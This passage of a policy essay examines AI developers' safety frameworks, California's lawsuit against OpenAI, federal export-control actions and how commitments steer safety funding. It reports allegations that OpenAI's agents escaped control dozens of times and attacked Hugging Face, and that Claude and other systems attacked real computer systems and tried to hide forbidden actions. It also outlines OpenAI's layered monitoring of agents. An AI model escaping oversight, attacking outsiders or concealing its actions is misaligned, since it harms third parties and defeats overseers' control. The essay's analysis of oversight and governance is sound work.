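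Anthropic would not be entirely free to ignore its RSP promises. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, in any document, so Anthropic could abandon an RSP promise but could not lawfully pretend to be keeping it. The attorney general might also argue that the RSP is a framework under the law, which defines one broadly as documented protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Anthropic could reply that the law requires one framework and that it has supplied one. No court appears to have decided the question.

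The new laws also affect how much credit Anthropic should get for the Risk Reports that partly replaced its pause commitment. Williams and Freund note that the reports' contents are broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the European Code already expect companies to give regulators, so Anthropic had to do some of this work anyway. Publishing it still adds to public disclosure, because California's public records law exempts the summaries the state receives.

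### California's complaint against OpenAI

The most serious legal test of a company's safety promises came under older laws. On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which its agents had escaped control. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conditions that endanger the community.

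The deception claim depends on what OpenAI had promised. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to the state's description of OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

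Bonta also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies, including the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

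OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). A spokesperson added that the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry. The first point may be true, but it only partly answers the accusation, because other companies' difficulties with misalignment would not show that OpenAI had monitored its agents as it had promised.

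Bonta probably preferred the older laws because they offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only a fine for breach of a framework. In this suit, the state wants a court order to stop the dangerous testing, the surrender of profits, and up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, under the same law and a related one, for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalties were that high because the courts had counted each misleading communication as a separate violation.

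The state already had an agreement with OpenAI. In 2025 Bonta was among the officials who approved the company's corporate restructuring, and in return he obtained binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The state could ask for more than a pledge because OpenAI needed its approval, but the agreement did not prevent the July attack.

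In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a group of state attorneys general asserts that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. Most states have such laws, so other states could bring similar cases without passing anything like SB 53.

### Will companies promise less?

California's two claims give companies different incentives. The more a company has promised, the stronger the deception claim. If OpenAI had never described its monitoring, Bonta would have had much less to call misleading. A lawyer might therefore advise other developers to replace "we will monitor all agents" with "we may use monitoring where appropriate".

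They cannot escape the nuisance claim this way, because it concerns the danger itself. A company that promised nothing and let its agents attack strangers could still lose. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release on the suit, argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The nuisance claim addresses harms that fall mostly on outsiders, which Responsible Care seemed to handle poorly. But nuisance law is vague, and courts may take years to decide what it requires of an AI developer.

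The suit could also discourage candour. Bonta cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, made over nearly a decade, as evidence that it should have foreseen this one. The figure of more than 80 incidents also came from OpenAI, and a rival with worse records might have had fewer to disclose. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to record and report losses of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, so that no company would benefit from failing to look for them.

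So far, little evidence suggests that liability has changed what companies write. Phrases such as "may consider" were already common in frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and Karnofsky had been pushing to loosen Anthropic's commitments for about a year before February 2026. OpenAI still published another document on managing frontier risk two days after California sued it. The next edition of its Preparedness Framework will provide better evidence, especially if it makes firm promises about monitoring optional.

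Companies will most likely make more modest promises and keep more of them. That would help anyone who now trusts a promise too much. But it would do little to restrain the companies unless lawmakers also set standards that apply regardless of what a company has promised. SB 53 has few such standards, and the European Code has somewhat more.

### When the government acts directly

In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication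 on law and national security, described the result as a de facto licensing system.

The export-control action kept two models off the market for 19 days. In nearly three years, Anthropic had not announced any release delayed by its RSP. If restraint means stopping a company from doing something profitable that it wants to do, the export-control action is the clearest example since 2023, and it did not result from a voluntary commitment.

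It also shows how requests for voluntary cooperation can work when the government has powers it could use instead. OpenAI may have had its own good reasons to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. The nuclear industry's INPO benefits from a similar threat, but nuclear operators can read the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules. The Trump administration has kept its rulebook for frontier models private, so the public cannot tell whether officials are acting for reasons of safety, trade or politics.

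SB 53 and federal review have nearly opposite strengths. Californians can read the law and each company's framework, and a company can challenge a penalty in court, but the state cannot use the law to keep a dangerous model off the market if the developer has followed its own framework. Federal officials have shown they can remove a model within days, without having to establish that its developer broke a promise. A developer that gets through their review can also tell customers that the government saw the model before release and let it proceed, which may reassure them more than any framework the company wrote itself.

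## How the commitments affect which safety work is funded

A company that can release a model only after certain tests and with certain safeguards has to pay for both. One hypothesis is that commitments of this kind raise demand for work that allows a release, such as dangerous-capability tests, misuse filters and monitoring, relative to work that might show a model should not be built or that supports the case for stopping development.

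A company could lean this way without bad faith. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would earn $100 million a month for 20 months. A filter that lets the company start selling a month earlier is worth up to $100 million. A study with a one-in-twenty chance of showing that the company should abandon the model would cost it, on average, $100 million in lost sales. The company might still want the study if it feared a disaster or cared enough about the public, but it could justify the filter by the added sales alone.

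The hypothesis concerns relative amounts, so spending on both kinds of work could rise. Many tests could support releasing a model or count against it, and the important difference is what the company can do about a bad result. If a model turns out to help novices make bioweapons, the company can add a classifier and still sell the model. If researchers found that a model was hiding aims of its own, and nobody knew how to remove them, the only safe response might be to stop.

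### Where Anthropic's policy directed effort

The clearest evidence that a commitment directed effort comes from Anthropic, which says that it developed its classifiers to comply with ASL-3 and that some other companies have since built similar ones for bioweapons. Karnofsky's account supports this, but he adds that safety-minded employees do much of the work the policy creates, so complying with it can take them away from what they would otherwise consider most important. He wondered whether making models very hard to jailbreak on a few subjects was better than making them somewhat hard to jailbreak on many.

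The policy similarly led Anthropic to build up its security staff faster, but also to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky worried that the company had neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

Karnofsky's account is good evidence that commitments can crowd out other safety work. It is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because Karnofsky doesn't suggest that the neglected work would have revealed a reason to stop. Ordinary security helps a company keep operating just as much as protecting the weights does.

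The ASL-4 requirements, by contrast, seemed so far out of reach that the policy no longer gave the work much direction. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste resources or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. In 2023 Hubinger had wanted frameworks to block scaling until researchers learned to test whether a model *would* do something dangerous. Anthropic's experience suggests that such a research gap may attract little focused effort if nobody can see how to close it in time. Commitments seem to direct effort best towards problems that a company expects to solve before its next few releases.

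The large laboratory trial that Anthropic funded fits the hypothesis less well. Anthropic had already activated its ASL-3 protections, so it did not need the result to release models under them. A reassuring result could have helped it relax the protections, and an alarming one would have strengthened its case for government action, but the actual results were ambiguous.

Anthropic kept working on bioweapons classifiers after it dropped its pause commitment. Its February 2026 roadmap set a goal of matching its bug bounty programme at finding jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. It built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. A published target can apparently direct research without the threat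 of a pause, at least when the problem is tractable. Anthropic also kept the subject from its old policy, perhaps because it already had the staff and tools to work on it.

### OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that use little compute and inspect a model's internal activity at every step as it produces text. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

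OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of computing, so monitoring $50 million worth of computing would cost about $10 million. The company cited both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for strengthening its safeguards, so the framework does not account for the whole cost.

OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This rule probably owes more to the attack than to the framework, since it also covers models well below the Critical threshold. On 7 August, after deciding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The framework best explains that addition. OpenAI also gave the possible Critical rating as its reason for testing Astra's safeguards more heavily, so that they would be suitable for a model it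 intended to release.

The 20% figure therefore does not measure what the framework costs. Not all of the monitoring serves only to clear a model for sale. Much of it covers internal research, and the monitoring can interrupt a training run as well as make one acceptable.

### The change in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model works by examining its internal activity. They might one day find dangerous aims that a model's answers conceal, so their work is among the most likely to give developers a reason to stop development. Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued a complete account of the mechanisms inside neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

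Lindsey gives three reasons for this change, which could otherwise look like research that helps with the next release displacing research that might reveal a deeper problem. First, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needed people who could find out why. Second, models were getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from the outside. Third, a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was working well enough for Anthropic to use the results in its monitors.

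Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) described the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. The team had already published negative results for one of the field's main tools. Two rival companies reached much the same conclusion, and Google's team did so before the attacks of summer 2026. The tractability of the research problems explains the change at both companies better than either company's framework does.

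It is also unclear whether the change favours release. Monitors help a company keep using its models, but an investigation into why a model attacked someone could give the company a strong reason to stop using it. Anthropic's team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

### What companies publish

Studies of published papers cover far more work than these examples, but they measure what researchers chose to publish rather than what companies paid for. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 about developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each to one category. The categories can be grouped roughly by their relation to the hypothesis:

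| Categories | Papers | Relation to release |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes models more useful as well as safer |
| Robustness, safety evaluations, removing dangerous knowledge | 21 | Mostly helps to clear a model for release |
| Interpretability | 19 | Could support release or stopping |
| Power-seeking, honesty, deliberately misaligned test models | 7 | Could reveal a reason to stop |
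| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | Could replace current kinds of model |

Delaney and colleagues did not group the categories this way, and some papers could be placed in a different row. Still, papers that mostly help with release outnumber by three to one those most likely to reveal a reason to stop. That fits the hypothesis, but the largest category, training on human feedback, suggests a simpler explanation. It began partly as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots much more helpful, so companies would have paid for it without any safety framework.

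The count also does not compare the years before and after the first frameworks, and it leaves out unpublished work. This omission probably affects the count for robustness research most, because explaining a defence can help an attacker get round it. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling models that might be misaligned, yet two years later OpenAI was spending heavily on monitoring to control such models. A small number of papers can therefore be a poor guide to what a company will soon fund.

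Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a larger sample and a broader definition of safety. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by authors at five companies and six American universities. Using a language model to help, they classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before release. Of the companies' papers on generative AI, 4% dealt with a set of high-risk uses and problems that arise after release, such as medical use and misinformation, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. After adjustment for each institution's share of the authors, the companies' count of papers on misinformation was 8 and the universities' was 53.

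Companies have far better data on how people use their models than universities do, so one might have expected the opposite. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic dangers. Companies have little reason to publish evidence that could help someone sue them. The researchers found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, which will have missed some, but the gap on misinformation is probably too large for that to explain it.

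Research on persuasion counts against a strong version of the hypothesis. From December 2023 until April 2025, OpenAI's framework listed persuasion as a catastrophic risk with its own thresholds. Yet Strauss and colleagues found only about six papers from all five companies on persuasion, flattery, addiction and related behaviour, in a sample that covers most of that period. Listing the danger evidently did not lead to much published research on it. OpenAI did test for persuasion but reported the results in system cards, which the study excluded, so a framework may lead to many tests without leading to much research.

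*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) argues that frameworks determine which tests people build, and that the tests influence which research is "fundable and publishable". Most frameworks, for example, have no threshold for racial discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's cover discrimination in some form. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5% of papers (about 35 a year) to 6.4% (nearly 1,300 a year), overtaking ethics. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and 11% mentioned harms that directly affect society, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

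These figures show a large difference in subject matter, but they don't show that frameworks caused it. Silva had to define safety in advance, and the definition centred on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe while assigning discrimination to ethics, so papers about race were likely to be classified as ethics. ChatGPT also appeared during this period and gave researchers powerful models to study. Still, the growth of safety research is striking, and the companies' choice of dangers probably influenced it.

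### Safety tests that reward bigger models

Money for safety can also end up paying for ordinary capability research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether better scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models' safety, reflect anything beyond general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge. Then they measured how closely the models' ranking by that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to look less safe.

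| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to tricks by users | -0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's opinion | -0.67 |
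| WMDP biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | -0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were closely tied to general capability, so a company could improve its scores simply by training a bigger model. In one case they describe, Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias test as a measure of safety, though that part was meant only for comparison with the questions that actually test for bias. Scores on that part have a correlation of 0.77 with general capability, close to the correlation of about 0.82 between the math sections of the SAT and ACT.

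Ren and colleagues suggest that this kind of safetywashing happens because companies want good publicity, researchers want grants, and people tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety. None of these causes depends on a safety framework, though a framework gives a company another place to advertise its scores.

The results are fairly favourable to the frameworks. The frameworks' thresholds mostly concern weapons and cyberattacks, and their safeguards have to resist jailbreaks. On benchmarks for these dangers, a company can't improve its score just by scaling. If commitments have moved money from tests like TruthfulQA to tests of bioweapons knowledge, they have probably reduced safetywashing. But a low correlation with general capabilities does not make a test good, and Ren and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier. Several of these researchers work at the Center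 for AI Safety, which helped create the weapons benchmark.

### Who pays for safety work outside the companies

The best evidence that a pledge directed outside funding comes from the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The money was mainly for new evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Forum described the fund as an important part of meeting the companies' White House pledge to help outsiders find flaws in their models. The pledge therefore led to spending on tests, as the hypothesis predicts.

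The other large funders support a much wider range of work:

| Funder | Sum announced | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million (October 2023) | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Coefficient Giving | About $40 million (February 2025) | Technical safety research on 21 subjects |
| Alignment Project | £15 million (July 2025), then £27 million (February 2026) | Research on alignment and control |
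| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, with no fixed timetable (October 2025) | Health and "AI resilience" |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $6 million fundraising target (December 2025) | Mainly the case for an international halt |

These sums cover different periods and shouldn't be added together. The last is also a target for donations rather than a grant.

Karnofsky promoted the first frameworks while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its 2025 call for research proposals covered ways of breaking safeguards, but also experiments on deceptive models, interpretability and theoretical work. It funded better capability tests through a separate call. Coefficient Giving had been concerned about catastrophic risks from AI for years, and that concern can explain both its grants and its staff's interest in frameworks.

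The Alignment Project counts against the hypothesis. The UK AI Security Institute runs it, but Anthropic supported it from the start, and OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million. Much of the research is at too early a stage to help with any particular release, so companies do pay for such work, though these are tiny amounts for them.

The OpenAI Foundation could eventually outspend all the other funders, depending on how it divides its $25 billion between health and AI. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so most of its wealth depends on the company's success. That is a reason to doubt that it will pay many people to argue for stopping development, whatever OpenAI's framework requires.

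Advocates of a halt have some wealthy supporters. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the wealth of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, matched the first $1.6 million of donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, invested early in Anthropic and contributed to the AI Safety Fund. Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper in 2021, two years before the first frameworks. The institute spends money on many things besides calls to pause.

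A few donors' beliefs can therefore matter more than any general trend. Companies have never been likely to fund campaigns against their own products, and Anthropic's $20 million for candidates who favour safeguards is probably close to the most a company would do. Supporting the hypothesis would require evidence that frameworks reassured donors and so led them to move money away from advocates of stopping AI development. No such evidence appears to exist, although Habryka's complaint that Anthropic's promise had quietened its critics suggests how this could happen.

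### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies on donations, including $17 million raised in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which collects large gifts from philanthropists. AI companies give it free access to models and computing credits, but it does not accept payment from them for its evaluations. Not taking payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although METR still needs companies to give it access to their models. Government institutes are in a similar position, since taxpayers fund their work and companies mostly decide what access to give.

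Other evaluators sell their services. Irregular, a security firm that has tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors. A firm like this can grow faster than a charity and may attract specialists a charity could not afford, but its customers are the companies whose models it judges.

Delaney and colleagues foresaw that a company that writes its own tests might make them too easy, and that hiring an outsider would only partly solve the problem, since the company could choose one with easier tests. They compare this with accountancy, where auditors have sometimes been too lenient with the clients who pay them. They want governments and philanthropists to fund evaluations however much the companies spend. Another solution would be to charge every developer a fee and let a public body choose the evaluator.

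Under the White House accord, six companies have to find outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, but the accord does not specify who pays or on what terms. If all six hire commercial firms, the accord will have created a market in which the buyers want permission to continue development. That market could still produce more honest information than the companies published before, particularly if evaluators insist on the right to publish bad results.

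### How much the commitments explain

Some of this spending would have happened anyway, because the dangers are real. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and a responsible company would want to test for that even if it hadn't promised to. DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, has reportedly tested its models for dangerous abilities. METR's founders tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, six months before the first RSP. The frameworks were built partly around tests that researchers were already developing.

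The commitments probably had more effect on which tests and safeguards companies finished, and how quickly. Anthropic might have built some kind of bioweapons filter without an RSP, but Karnofsky doubts it would have worked nearly as well. There is much less evidence that the commitments affected work that might show a model should not be built. Companies published little of this work before August 2024, but they may have published just as little before the frameworks existed, and no study has compared the two periods.

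Changes to the frameworks offer a better test. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. If frameworks affect what companies fund, work on the subject should have grown at Google DeepMind and shrunk at OpenAI, at least until OpenAI signed the European Code in July 2025 and agreed to assess the risk again. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 allows a similar comparison. Under the old policy, staff had a reason to work on safeguards for much more capable models, because without them the company would have had to pause development. If that work shrank after the change while work on classifiers continued, the commitment had been supporting some of the research that companies would neglect under the hypothesis. Outsiders would need records of staff time and computing power by project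 to make these comparisons, and no company publishes them.
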